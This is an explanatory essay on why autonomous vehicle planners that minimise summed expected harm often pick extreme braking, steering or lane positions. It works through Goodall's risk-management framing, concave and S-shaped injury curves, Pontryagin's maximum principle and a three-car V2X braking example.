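# Minimising total harm and extreme control choices in autonomous vehicles

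## What does it mean for a vehicle to minimise total harm?

An autonomous vehicle is driven by software, which reads cameras, radar and other sensors, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go, and sets the steering, brakes and accelerator many times a second. This is nearly always routine, but occasionally every possible course puts somebody at risk, and the software needs a rule for choosing among them. An obvious rule is to estimate the total harm each course would do to everyone affected and take the course with the least. Following this rule strictly often makes the vehicle brake as hard as it can, steer as sharply as it can, or drive as close to one road user as the lane allows.

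Vehicles will need such a rule even with better sensors. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, surrounded by queued cars, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect knowledge and near-instant reactions, the vehicle cannot avoid a collision. A human driver would decide what to do on the spot, but an automated vehicle follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should try to achieve.

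### The terms and the formula

The vehicle's control, written u, is the steering, braking and acceleration it sets at each moment. Its feasible set is all the controls or positions open to it, given its tyres, brakes, speed and surroundings. Rain or a wall beside the road shrinks this set. An extreme choice, such as full braking, lies at the edge of the set, while an intermediate choice, such as braking at half force, lies inside the edge.

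Each control has consequences for people. Number the people affected 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let i stand for any one of them. Then pᵢ(u) is the probability that person i is hurt if the vehicle applies control u, and sᵢ(u) is the severity of the injury if it happens. Multiplying the two gives that person's expected harm. The total-harm objective is the rule that the vehicle should choose the u in its feasible set with the lowest value of

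H(u) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(u) sᵢ(u)

where Σᵢ means "add up over everyone affected", occupants included, and wᵢ is the weight on person i. If everybody counts the same, every wᵢ is 1. A designer who wanted extra protection for pedestrians could give them a larger weight.

Multiplying probability by severity loses some information. An expected harm of 0.02 can mean a 2% chance of the worst possible injury or a 20% chance of an injury a tenth as bad, and both add the same amount to the total.

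Working planners calculate much the same product. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) multiply the probability of a collision by an estimate of harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is the probability of a serious injury, which they calculate from the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle and area of impact, using a statistical curve fitted to American crash records. They leave out damage to property and deliberately exclude the age and gender of the people involved.

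Goodall had earlier written down what he called a primitive form of the objective, which sums severity times probability over the possible outcomes of a path instead of over persons. In his example, an automated vehicle is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash; hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both; or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus returns to its own lane. The bus is unlikely to do so, and if it doesn't, the two vehicles collide with a small overlap, which carries a greater risk of injury than a full frontal crash.

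Goodall gives no numbers for the three paths, but invented ones show how the formula works. Suppose the total severity is 8 for leaving the bridge, 6 for the head-on crash and 10 for a failed squeeze. If the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back, the squeeze has an expected severity of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the vehicle should take the head-on crash, at 6. The squeeze becomes the best path only when that chance passes 40%. Goodall says the probabilities are the hardest part of the formula technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because somebody has to put death, injury and wrecked property on one scale.

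It also matters whose risk the planner counts. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios using risk from the vehicle's perspective, risk from the other road users' perspective, and the average of the two. Compared with using only the vehicle's perspective, averaging raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The version that left out the vehicle's own risk had the highest combined cost because it put so much risk on the vehicle. These figures are simulated risk costs, not injury counts, but they show that a planner that leaves someone out of the sum can end up with a higher total.

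### Why the rule counts as utilitarian, and where it falls short of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the moral view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. Chappell and colleagues, in *Types of Utilitarianism*, divide it into four elements, three of which appear in the formula. Consequentialism holds that only consequences matter, and H(u) has no terms for promises, rights or who caused the danger. Impartiality holds that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it, which corresponds to setting every wᵢ to 1. Aggregationism holds that the value of an outcome is a sum over individuals, which the Σ represents. The formula also includes probabilities, because nobody can foresee how a swerve will turn out, and this makes the rule similar to expectational utilitarianism, the version that promotes expected well-being.

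In engineering, Geisslinger and colleagues also describe minimising overall risk as a utilitarian approach, and call it the "Bayes principle". They divide the sum of the risks by the number of road users, but this doesn't change which path has the lowest risk, because the number is the same for every path the vehicle could take at that moment.

The fourth element is welfarism, the claim that the value of an outcome depends wholly on the well-being of the people in it. The total-harm objective covers only part of well-being, because it counts injury but leaves out other components, such as getting to work on time and having a ride that does not make passengers sick. If a vehicle's only objective were to minimise harm, there would be a strong reason to keep it parked. Roboticists call a milder form of this the "freezing robot problem", which Geisslinger and colleagues cite when they say that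 driving at all means accepting some residual risk. Societies accept such risk too. Chappell and colleagues point out that extremely low speed limits would save lives, and that most people judge the inconvenience to so many drivers to be worse.

If a vehicle's objective covers convenience as well as harm, how much convenience counts depends on the monetary value assigned to each. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, cites two values that the United States Department of Transportation recommended at the time: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, one death weighs as much as about 707,000 hours of travel time, or about 81 years.

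Goodall also reprints a worked list from a Google patent by Teller and Lombrozo (2015). An automated vehicle is behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. The list includes four possible collisions that could result from the move, each with a magnitude and a probability. Being hit from behind, for instance, has magnitude 10,000 and probability 0.03%, for a penalty of 3. The penalties for the four collisions total 6.5, and two entries for lost sensor information add 1.5. If the vehicle has a right turn planned, interference with the route adds another 50. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples, but with these figures the penalty for interfering with the right turn is more than seven times the penalty for all four collisions combined. A pure total-harm objective would not include a penalty for the right turn.

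The two kinds of objective are most alike in an emergency, when a few seconds of delay or a hard jolt hardly matter compared with an injury. Geisslinger and colleagues built their planner this way. In ordinary driving, it adds up terms for risk, mobility and comfort. When no path both avoids a collision and stays below a set risk limit, it uses only the risk term, which also accounts for how the risk is shared.

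A second difference is the baseline for measuring harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, count as harm only a fall below some default level of well-being. In one of their examples, a doctor can prescribe medicine, which keeps a patient stable at a well-being of 0.5, or operate, which cures the patient (1) but carries a probability p of death (0). Surgery has the higher expected well-being whenever p is below 0.5. But if the patient has grown used to life on the medicine, so that 0.5 is the default, the medicine does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimising harm then means leaving the patient uncured. In H(u) the default is being uninjured, and the vehicle can never improve on that, so benefits do not count.

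### From two options to a steering wheel

Popular discussion of these choices usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either stay in its lane and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

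Goodall accepts that such cases are useful for drawing out people's intuitions and for testing a proposed strategy, but he thinks research should move beyond them. In real traffic, a vehicle seldom has exactly two options, and the outcomes are almost never certain. A vehicle may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two gives a 63% chance of a person in the road ahead, compared with a 2% chance of a car in the next lane. Whether to change lanes also depends on how bad each collision would be.

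He proposes to treat the matter as risk management instead, multiplying the magnitude of every possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each alternative, and comparing the totals. He acknowledges that this rests on utilitarianism, and considers it an advantage that the method always recommends some action, whereas a vehicle bound by rules may stop on a fast road when two of them conflict. The method also makes how far to keep from a pedestrian, or where to drive within the lane, an ethical decision, because software repeats any small imbalance of risk until it shows up in actual crashes.

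Goodall's answer to the tunnel case is an option that the two-option version leaves out. The car could swerve as far as possible without hitting the wall, in the hope that the child moves just enough to survive. Goodall describes this as balancing the risk, and it does look like a compromise between the child's death and the occupant's. But it is an extreme steering choice. Each further bit of swerve gives the child more room and, in this account, does the occupant no harm until the car touches the wall, so the car swerves right up to that limit.

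When steering and braking vary continuously, harm varies with them and can be drawn as a curve, whose shape matters a good deal. A convex curve gets steeper as exposure rises. Braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed, so going from 90 to 100 km/h adds nearly three times as much distance as going from 30 to 40. A concave curve gets flatter as exposure rises. Someone caught in heavy rain without a coat gets most of their soaking in the first few minutes, and another ten make little difference. A straight line has constant steepness. Real harm estimates can mix these shapes. The curve that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to crash records is S-shaped, so harm climbs ever more steeply with the violence of the impact up to a midpoint and then levels off towards its maximum.

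### The two-person lane example

In the simplest case, each person's expected harm changes linearly with the vehicle's position. Suppose a vehicle has to pass between two people, A and B, and can choose only its position across the lane, x. The feasible set runs from x = 0, where the vehicle is as close to B as it can get, to x = 1, where it is as close to A as it can get. A's expected harm is 0.02x and B's is 0.03(1 − x). B is more vulnerable, perhaps a cyclist while A is in a car. The numbers are illustrative, and both people have a weight of 1.

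The total is

H(x) = 0.02x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.03 − 0.01x

which falls steadily as x rises.

| Position x | Expected harm to A | Expected harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

Every move of 0.1 towards A adds 0.002 to A's expected harm and takes 0.003 off B's, so total expected harm falls by 0.001. This reduction is the same at every point in the lane, so a vehicle that minimises total harm moves as far towards A as the lane allows, to x = 1, where A's expected harm is 0.02 and B's is zero.

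*Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent granted to Google, describes a similar situation, in which a vehicle with a bus or truck on one side and a small car on the other shifts from the centre of its lane towards the small car. Goodall takes the aim to be maximising net safety, presumably because hitting the small car would be less severe. The patent mentions a more mundane reason, that trucks tend to wobble. It also assigns each neighbouring vehicle a desired distance and a weight, and describes a path biased to one side of the lane's centre. That path may stay well short of the lane's edge, whereas the vehicle in the two-person example moves all the way to it.

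Moving from the middle of the lane to x = 1 lowers the total harm by a fifth but doubles the expected harm to A. Why is the total lowest at the edge, when a small shift from the middle would already help B? If the arithmetic is right, should the vehicle act on it?

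## Why does minimising a sum of harms push the choice to an extreme?

In the lane example, every small move towards A raises A's expected harm and lowers B's. The move reduces the total as long as B's harm falls by more than A's rises, so the best position is usually where the two changes become equal. In this example they are never equal, because both harm curves are straight lines. With other curves, minimising the total can leave the vehicle in the middle of the lane. The reason is easiest to see with a choice made once, such as one lane position or one braking force, before letting the controls vary over time.

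### Straight-line harms

A straight-line total has the form H(x) = c + mx, where c is the total at x = 0 and m is the change in the total as the vehicle crosses the whole lane. If m is negative, moving right always lowers the total, so the minimum is at the right-hand end; if m is positive, it is at the left-hand end. In the lane example, c is 0.03 and m is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the vehicle moves all the way right, to x = 1.

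The sign of m determines the direction, but its size makes no difference to how far the vehicle goes. Suppose A's expected harm were 0.0299x, almost as steep as B's. Crossing the whole lane would then lower the total from 0.03 to 0.0299, a third of one per cent, and the vehicle would still cross the whole lane. (This also makes the choice fragile, since a tiny error in the estimates could send the vehicle to the opposite side.)

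The choice stays at an extreme even when people are given different weights, which *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) calls ethical valences. In the lane example, the vehicle stays at x = 1 if the weight on A is below 1.5 and moves to x = 0 if it is above 1.5. A designer who gradually raised A's weight to move the vehicle towards the middle would see no change until it jumped to the other side.

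At a weight of exactly 1.5, the total is 0.03 everywhere, so a planner needs a second rule to choose a position. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) includes such a rule. Its planner first finds the lowest total risk within fixed limits on acceleration and steering, then takes the path with the least steering effort among those with that risk. In the lane, a rule like this would keep the vehicle where it was if every position tied. But it only breaks ties, so if one edge were even slightly safer, the vehicle would go there.

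The same argument applies to several controls at once. If total harm is a linear function of braking and steering, and each has its own fixed limits, minimising it sets each control to one of its limits, which is a corner of the feasible set. On real tyres, braking and steering share the same grip, so the feasible set is roughly a disc and the best point lies on its rim, at perhaps 60% of maximum braking and 80% of maximum steering. This choice is still extreme because it uses all of the tyres' grip, even though neither control is at its own maximum.

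### Concave harms

With concave harm curves, the middle of the lane can be worse than either side. Suppose A's expected harm is 0.02√x and B's is 0.03√(1 − x), so each person's harm rises fastest when their exposure is low. The total is 0.030 at x = 0 and 0.020 at x = 1, but 0.035 halfway between, because there the vehicle exposes both people to most of the harm it could do them.

There is a short proof that this always happens. A concave curve never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. Adding two concave curves gives another concave curve, so if each person's harm is concave in x, the total is too. Now take any position x between the ends of the lane, 0 and 1. The height of the line joining the two ends of the total curve, measured at x, is

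(1 − x)H(0) + xH(1)

The line's height at x is a weighted average of H(0) and H(1), so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. H(x) is at least as high as the line, so it cannot be lower than that either. No position inside the lane can therefore give less total harm than the better of the two ends.

Bauer's principle generalises this to several controls. If the total is continuous and concave, and the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, then at least one extreme point of the set minimises the total. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An extreme point is one that doesn't lie between two other points of the set. A lane's extreme points are its two ends, a rectangle's are its four corners, and a disc's are all the points on its rim. A total whose graph is a straight line counts as concave, so the principle also covers the original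 lane example.

Concave harm curves produce extreme choices even when there is no reason to favour either person. If A and B both had expected harm of the form 0.02√exposure, the total would be 0.020 at either side and 0.028 in the middle. Minimising the total would then send the vehicle all the way to one side, no matter which. If harm instead rose linearly with exposure, the total for two equally vulnerable people would be the same at every position, so the vehicle could stay in the middle.

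### Totals that fall all the way

If total harm keeps falling as a control input increases, it is lowest at the input's upper limit, whatever the curvature of the total. The simplest example is braking for an obstacle with nobody behind the vehicle. Braking harder lowers the impact speed and makes nobody worse off, so the vehicle should brake as hard as it can.

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a steering system designed around a case in which a car with two occupants can either stay on course and hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. The car applies its emergency brakes either way. In one simulation, it is travelling at 20 metres per second with about 10 metres to go and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second, so it hits at 17.3 metres per second. By the same calculation,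 it would hit at 18.7 with half the braking force. The system estimates the injuries on each path, using the crumpling of the car for the barrier and impact speed for the pedestrians. It then converts both estimates to a common scale of cost and steers onto the path with the lower cost.

Pickering and Burnham seem to have come closest in published work to deriving extreme controls from a utilitarian objective, but they fall short of a general derivation, and none appears to exist. The car brakes fully because this makes both crashes milder, and a rule that considered only the worst-off person would also recommend it. The steering is all-or-nothing because they gave the car two paths, so any rule that picked one of them would also give all-or-nothing steering. The car doesn't even steer as sharply as it could, since reaching the pedestrians takes a steering angle of 8.6 degrees and the limit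 they set is 10 degrees.

The controls also don't have to be extreme together. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, because of how tyres grip and how little a car would know in such an emergency. If the car brakes as hard as it can, its braking is extreme but its steering stays in the middle of its range.

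When another driver is following closely, even the braking force that minimises total harm can lie between zero and the maximum. Let b be the braking force as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that expected harm is 0.1(1 − b)² to a person ahead and 0.02b² to the driver behind. Full braking gives a total of 0.020, while braking at 83% of the maximum gives the lowest total, 0.017. The last 17% of braking force reduces expected harm to the person ahead only slightly, because the impact is already mild, and increases expected harm to the driver behind by more.

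### When a sum gives an intermediate choice

The braking example has an intermediate minimum because both harm curves are convex. As the vehicle shifts risk from one person to another, each further shift does less good and more damage, so the vehicle should stop shifting risk when the good and the damage are equal. If the curves are concave, the point of equality is the worst position in the lane, because each further shift away from it, in either direction, does more good and less damage than the last.

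A convex version of the lane example can also show what happens when there are more people on one side. Let there be n_A people on A's side and n_B on B's. Suppose that moving away from somebody cuts their expected harm by the same fraction for every centimetre of extra room. The harms to the two sides are then

A's side: n_A·exp(−k(1 − x))

B's side: n_B·exp(−kx)

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how fast danger fades with distance. Each person's expected harm is 1 when the vehicle is as close to them as it can get. That figure is unrealistically high, but dividing all the harms by a thousand would not move the minimum.

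As x rises, A's side gains harm at a rate of k times its current harm, and B's side loses harm at a rate of k times its current harm. The two rates are equal when the two sides have the same harm, that is, when

n_A·exp(−k(1 − x)) = n_B·exp(−kx)

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for x gives

x = 1/2 + ln(n_B/n_A)/(2k)

If this value is above 1 or below 0, no position in the lane makes the rates equal, and the vehicle goes to the nearer edge. If the numbers on both sides are equal, the logarithm is zero and the vehicle stays in the middle.

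Now put one person on A's side and five on B's. These are again illustrative figures:

| k | Expected harm at the closest point, compared with the far side | Best position x | Total at best position | Total at x = 0.5 | Total at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.58 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.90 | 1.65 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1 | 2.12 | 2.83 | 2.12 |

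When k is 10, danger fades very quickly with distance. The vehicle minimises total harm by moving slightly away from the five people, but going right up to the one person would multiply the total by more than thirty. When k is 2, distance helps less and the vehicle goes most of the way to A. When k is 1.5, crossing from a person's side of the lane to the far side divides that person's expected harm by only 4.5. B's side has five times as many people, so the vehicle goes all the way to the edge. The vehicle goes to the edge whenever the ratio of the larger group to the smaller is at least exp(k), the factor by which crossing the lane reduces a person's expected harm. For k = 10, that would take more than 22,000 people on one side for each person on the other.

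An intermediate position can still distribute harm unequally. At x = 0.58, the person on A's side has an expected harm of 0.015, which is five times the 0.003 for each of the five people on the other side. It is also more than twice what that person would face if the vehicle were in the middle of the lane. This happens because the formula puts the vehicle where both sides have the same total harm, and A's side has only one person to bear it.

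The road can also turn an intermediate choice into an extreme one. If a deep pothole rules out every position between 0.4 and 0.6, the vehicle cannot reach 0.58, and the best remaining position is 0.6. This choice is extreme because it lies at the edge of the feasible set, even though it is near the middle of the lane.

Tolksdorf and colleagues found something closer to the graded behaviour in their simulations, where averaging the risks of everybody involved raised the vehicle's own risk by less than a tenth. At one T-junction, the vehicle that used the average waited for another car to pass before turning, and planned a path that moved to the right where an oncoming car would go by. They used a bell curve to model errors in predicting where vehicles would be. A bell curve falls off faster than an exponential far from its centre, so once two vehicles are reasonably far apart, a little extra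 room removes most of the remaining risk. This only partly supports the exponential model, because their planner also takes travel efficiency into account, which may explain some of the moderation.

Their vehicle also sometimes changed plans abruptly. When merging into a line of traffic, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back if they were less sure. It could not compromise by aiming halfway, because there was a car between the two gaps. The total harm is lower at each gap than between them, and a gradual change in the drivers' uncertainty can switch which gap has the lower total.

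### Injury curves bend both ways

The injury curve is usually convex in mild impacts and concave in severe ones. Very slow impacts seldom cause serious injury, so a little more speed makes little difference. The risk climbs quickly at moderate speeds. At very high speeds, serious injury is already so likely that more speed adds little to the risk.

Estimates from the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, have this shape. They are based on records of pedestrians struck in the United States between 1994 and 1998. A pedestrian hit at 16 mph has an estimated 10% risk of severe injury or death, and at 23 mph the risk is 25%. It reaches 50% at 31 mph, then climbs to 75% at 39 mph and 90% at 46 mph. Each extra mile per hour adds about two percentage points to the risk between 16 and 23 mph, about three between 23 and 39 mph, and about two again between 39 and 46 mph.

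Researchers often describe such data with a logistic curve, the S-shaped formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use for harm in their planner. A simple version, with illustrative numbers, is

p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(6 − 0.1s))

Here p is the probability of a serious injury, and s measures how violent the impact is. This differs from the severity in the formula for total harm, which describes the injury. The probability is 4.7% at s = 30, 50% at s = 60 and 73% at s = 70. The curve is convex below 60 and concave above it.

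Suppose the vehicle cannot avoid a total violence of S, but can divide it between two people in any proportion. This is artificial, since a real swerve would usually change the total as well, but it isolates the effect of the curve. Adding up the two probabilities of serious injury gives:

| Total violence S | Split evenly | Split one third to two thirds | All on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
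| 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 140 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

At S = 60, an even split exposes each of the two people to 30. Shifting the whole impact onto the first person would lower the second's probability of injury by about 0.045 but raise the first's by about 0.45, ten times as much. At S = 140, an even split exposes each person to 70. Shifting the whole impact onto the first person would then lower the second's probability of injury by 0.73 and raise the first's by only 0.27, because the first was already likely to be badly hurt. So a vehicle that minimises total harm splits mild impacts equally and puts the whole of a severe impact on one person.

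As S increases, the best choice switches suddenly from an even split to a one-sided one. The one-sided split totals 1.000 at both S = 119 and S = 121, while the even split rises from 0.975 to 1.025. The vehicle should therefore share at S = 119, but one person should take everything at S = 121. There is no range of S in which a moderately unequal split is best.

The objective, the two people and the formula for their injuries are the same at 119 and at 121. The only change is that an even split at 121 puts both people on the concave part of the curve. Extreme choices therefore depend on the shape of the harm curves as well as on summing. They arise when the curves are straight or concave over the relevant range, or when the total keeps falling right up to a limit.

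The speed at which the curve changes from convex to concave depends partly on which injuries are counted. *Influence of impact speed estimation errors* starts from a logistic curve, based on German crash records, that gives the probability that a struck pedestrian dies as 1/(1 + exp(6.9 − 0.090v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. The probability reaches 50% at about 77 km/h, so the curve is still convex at town speeds. The AAA Foundation's curve for severe injury or death reaches 50% at 31 mph (about 50 km/h). At 60 km/h, a planner that counted only deaths could therefore still be on the convex part of its curve, while one that also counted severe injuries would already be on the concave part.

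Some of the gap between these two curves may come from differences in the vehicles rather than in the definition of harm. The IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, points out that researchers must keep recalculating the curves as vehicles change, and that American results differ from European ones, probably because larger, taller vehicles are more common in the United States. The choice of formula also affects the results. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2017) reports a better fit to French data using the square of the impact speed in a cloglog curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic but not symmetrical. The switch from sharing to concentrating comes at exactly twice the midpoint here, but it need not with an asymmetrical curve.

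The best choice also depends on the number of people. If three people instead of two shared a total violence of 140 equally, each would be exposed to about 47, which is back on the convex part of the curve. Their probabilities of injury would add up to 0.63, compared with 1.00 if one person took all of it, so sharing would be best again.

The result is different again when the curve bends the opposite way, concave at first and convex later. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, studied how people perceive risks that a policy imposes, such as the risk of being drafted into the army. Perceived risk follows this kind of curve because people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Suppose one person in a group of 100 has to suffer some harm. The expected number of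 victims is one, however the policy divides the risk. Suppose also, for illustration, that a 1% chance feels like 5% and a 50% chance feels like 45%. Giving everybody a 1% chance then produces a perceived total of 5, tossing a coin between two people produces 0.9, and picking one person for certain produces 1, so the coin toss is the best of the three.

Heidari and colleagues found that, for one unit of harm, the perceived total is lowest when nearly all the risk is divided equally between two people, with at most a small chance left for a third. They were describing how people perceive policies, not recommending one, and they did not study vehicles. But their result shows that minimising a sum can concentrate risk on a few people without putting all of it on one. They also warn that sums of S-shaped functions lack the convenient properties of simpler ones. A planner with S-shaped harm curves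 and several people nearby cannot rely on a rule like Bauer's to find the minimum, and has to compare the possible divisions of risk in each case.

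## What happens when braking and steering are chosen over time?

A vehicle chooses a sequence of brake and steering settings, because each setting changes the speed and position from which it makes the next choice. The sequence might include full braking, coasting and half braking within the same two seconds.

### Braking for a single obstacle

The easiest case is again a car braking for an obstacle with nobody behind it. If the car starts at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its impact speed v is given by

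v² = v₀² − 2ad

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the obstacle is 12 metres away. Braking at 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²) gives an impact speed v of 11.4 m/s (v² = 129). Braking at 8 m/s² gives 5.7 m/s (v² = 33). Impact energy is proportional to v², so it falls linearly as the braking rate increases. The car loses 43% of its energy before impact in the first case and 85% in the second. If the brakes can manage at most 8 m/s², that is the constant rate that minimises impact energy.

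Full braking throughout is still best when the braking can vary over time. Every metre of full braking removes the same amount of energy, whether it comes early or late, so releasing the brakes anywhere along the 12 metres makes the crash worse. Braking late also makes it worse, because less distance is left to brake in. If the car brakes fully but starts half a second late, it has already travelled 7.5 of the 12 metres and hits the obstacle at 12.4 m/s, which is faster than if it had braked at half force from the start.

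Hardly anyone would object to an extreme choice here, because nobody bears more risk so that somebody else can bear less.

### The maximum principle

In 1956 the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated the maximum principle, a general test for the best sequence of controls. They first used it to find how a rocket could reach the highest final speed.

The usual way to find a minimum is to look for the point where the slope is zero. Hurák (2018) explains in *Pontryagin principle of maximum; time-optimal control* that this makes sense only if the best control lies strictly inside the set of allowed controls. In the braking example, impact energy is still falling when the brakes reach their limit, so the slope is never zero.

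The maximum principle replaces the hard problem of choosing a whole sequence of controls with an easier problem at each moment. It gives the vehicle's state, here its position and speed, a weight p(t), which is the amount by which the final harm would rise for each small unit added to the state at time t. If travelling 1 m/s faster now would add 0.01 to the expected harm of the eventual crash, the weight on speed is 0.01. At each moment, the best control minimises the harm accruing at that moment plus the change in the state multiplied by its weight. The lecture notes for the University of Notre Dame's *Optimal Control Theory* (2015) state this as a necessary condition, which means that every best sequence meets it but other sequences may meet it too.

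Write s for the state and u for the control. Suppose the control enters linearly, so that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u and harm accrues at the rate h(s) + q(s)u. The sum to minimise at each moment is then

h + qu + p(f + gu) = (h + pf) + σu, where σ = q + pg

The bracket does not depend on the controls, so only σu matters. The sum is lowest with u at its upper limit when σ is negative and at its lower limit when σ is positive. When σ changes sign, the best control jumps from one limit to the other, which is why σ is called the "switching function". Control that only switches between its two limits is called bang-bang control.

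In the braking example, q is zero because braking does no harm in itself, g is negative because braking lowers speed, and p is positive because extra speed always makes the crash worse. The switching function is therefore negative all the way to the obstacle, so the car never switches from full braking.

The total-harm objective fits the linear case fairly well. Harm depends on the vehicle's position and speed, and the brakes change its speed in proportion to the force they apply. The fit is rougher for steering. At small steering angles, the tyres' sideways force is roughly proportional to the angle, but it drops once the tyres start to slide, so the best angle in an emergency can be smaller than the largest the wheels allow.

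This test does not depend on the curvature of the harm curves, which matters greatly for a single choice. At any moment the vehicle's position and speed are already fixed, and only u is left to choose.

### The lane example over time

The two-person lane example can show a switch. Suppose x is in metres, so the lane has one metre of room, and the steering can accelerate the car sideways at up to 4 m/s². The car starts in the middle, going straight. The harms to A and B are rates per second, as if the car were passing a long line of people on each side.

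The safest position is still x = 1. The car gets there soonest by steering fully towards A for 0.35 seconds and then fully the other way for 0.35 seconds, so that its sideways motion stops at the edge. The switching function changes sign once, halfway through the move, because extra sideways speed gets the car to the better position sooner until then but would carry it past the edge afterwards.

If the car used only half its steering, the move would take 1.0 second instead of 0.7 and add about 0.0007 to the total expected harm. This is small compared with the 0.02 that accrues every second once the car is at the edge. A vehicle that minimises total harm would still steer fully, because its objective includes no penalty for steering hard.

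### When the switching function stays at zero

If the switching function stays at zero for some time, the test cannot be used to find the best control, because every control then gives the same sum. Control theorists call this period a singular arc. It is one way that intermediate controls can be best even when everything is linear in the control.

In the convex version of the lane, with one person on A's side and five on B's, the best position is 0.58. Once the car is at 0.58 and going straight, it should stay there by holding the steering in the middle of its range. The switching function is zero because a tiny move in either direction makes almost no difference to total harm. So convex harm curves can still produce intermediate controls, but only after the car has reached the best position.

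The car should still steer hard to get there. If it could set its sideways speed directly, it would move at full speed to 0.58 and stop. But steering sets sideways acceleration, which makes the solution much more complicated. In 1963 the control theorist Anthony Fuller described a problem of this kind, in which the cost is the squared distance from a target. The best control switches between its two limits infinitely many times, at shorter and shorter intervals, before it settles. *Fuller Phenomenon in multiple input control systems* (2014) credits Ivan Kupka with proving in 1990 that such behaviour, though unexpected when Fuller found it, is not exceptional. A real vehicle's software sets the controls at fixed intervals, so it could make only a finite number of these switches, but the car can still use extreme steering to reach an intermediate position.

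### Three cars in a line

Braking is harder to plan when another car is behind. *Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) analyses three automated cars driving in a line. (V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", is radio communication between vehicles and their surroundings.) The lead car meets an obstacle, brakes as hard as it can and sends a warning. The rear car also brakes as hard as it can once it reacts. Only the middle car can choose how hard to brake, and it must hold that braking rate until it stops.

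In the first example, the lead and rear cars are travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The middle car is travelling at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². It starts braking 0.5 seconds after the lead car, and the rear car starts after 0.8 seconds. The gaps are 12 metres in front of the middle car and 10 metres behind it.

The lead car travels 33.3 metres before it stops, so the middle car has 45.3 metres to stop behind it. The rear car needs 49.3 metres and starts 10 metres back, so the middle car must travel at least 39.3 metres to avoid being hit from behind. Braking at any steady rate between 4.46 and 5.34 m/s² stops the middle car between those two distances, and no cars collide. Full braking stops it after 32.1 metres, and the rear car hits it.

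Minimising total harm therefore keeps the middle car's braking well away from its limit. This does not contradict the maximum principle, because the middle car in this analysis makes a single choice of one constant rate. If it could vary its braking, it could coast for another 0.55 seconds and then brake fully. By illustrative arithmetic with the same figures, it would stop after 42 metres, just as it would at a steady 4.9 m/s², and would touch neither car. Full braking does harm in this example because it starts too early. The steady rate and the late full braking both give a total harm of zero, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

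With gaps of 5 and 7 metres, the middle car cannot avoid a crash, because it would have to stop within 38.3 metres to miss the lead car but travel at least 42.3 metres to avoid being hit by the rear one. If it brakes at less than 5.01 m/s², it hits the lead car first; if it brakes harder than that, the rear car hits it first. The lead car avoids a collision if the middle car brakes harder than 6.62 m/s², and the rear car does if the middle car brakes more gently than 4.14 m/s². (The paper prints "less than 6.62" for the lead car, but the collisions it describes require harder braking.) Total harm jumps at 5.01 m/s², because the first collision changes the speeds at which a second one would happen.

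To plan like this, the middle car needs to know the other cars' speeds, gaps, masses and braking limits, and when each will start to brake. The model in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024) allows for lost radio messages. The paper compares full braking as soon as a warning arrives with a plan in which the cars brake at agreed times and the middle car brakes less hard. It measures harm by impact speed in metres per second, adjusted for the cars' masses. In one example, the plan cuts the expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raises the chance of no accident from 15% to 94%.

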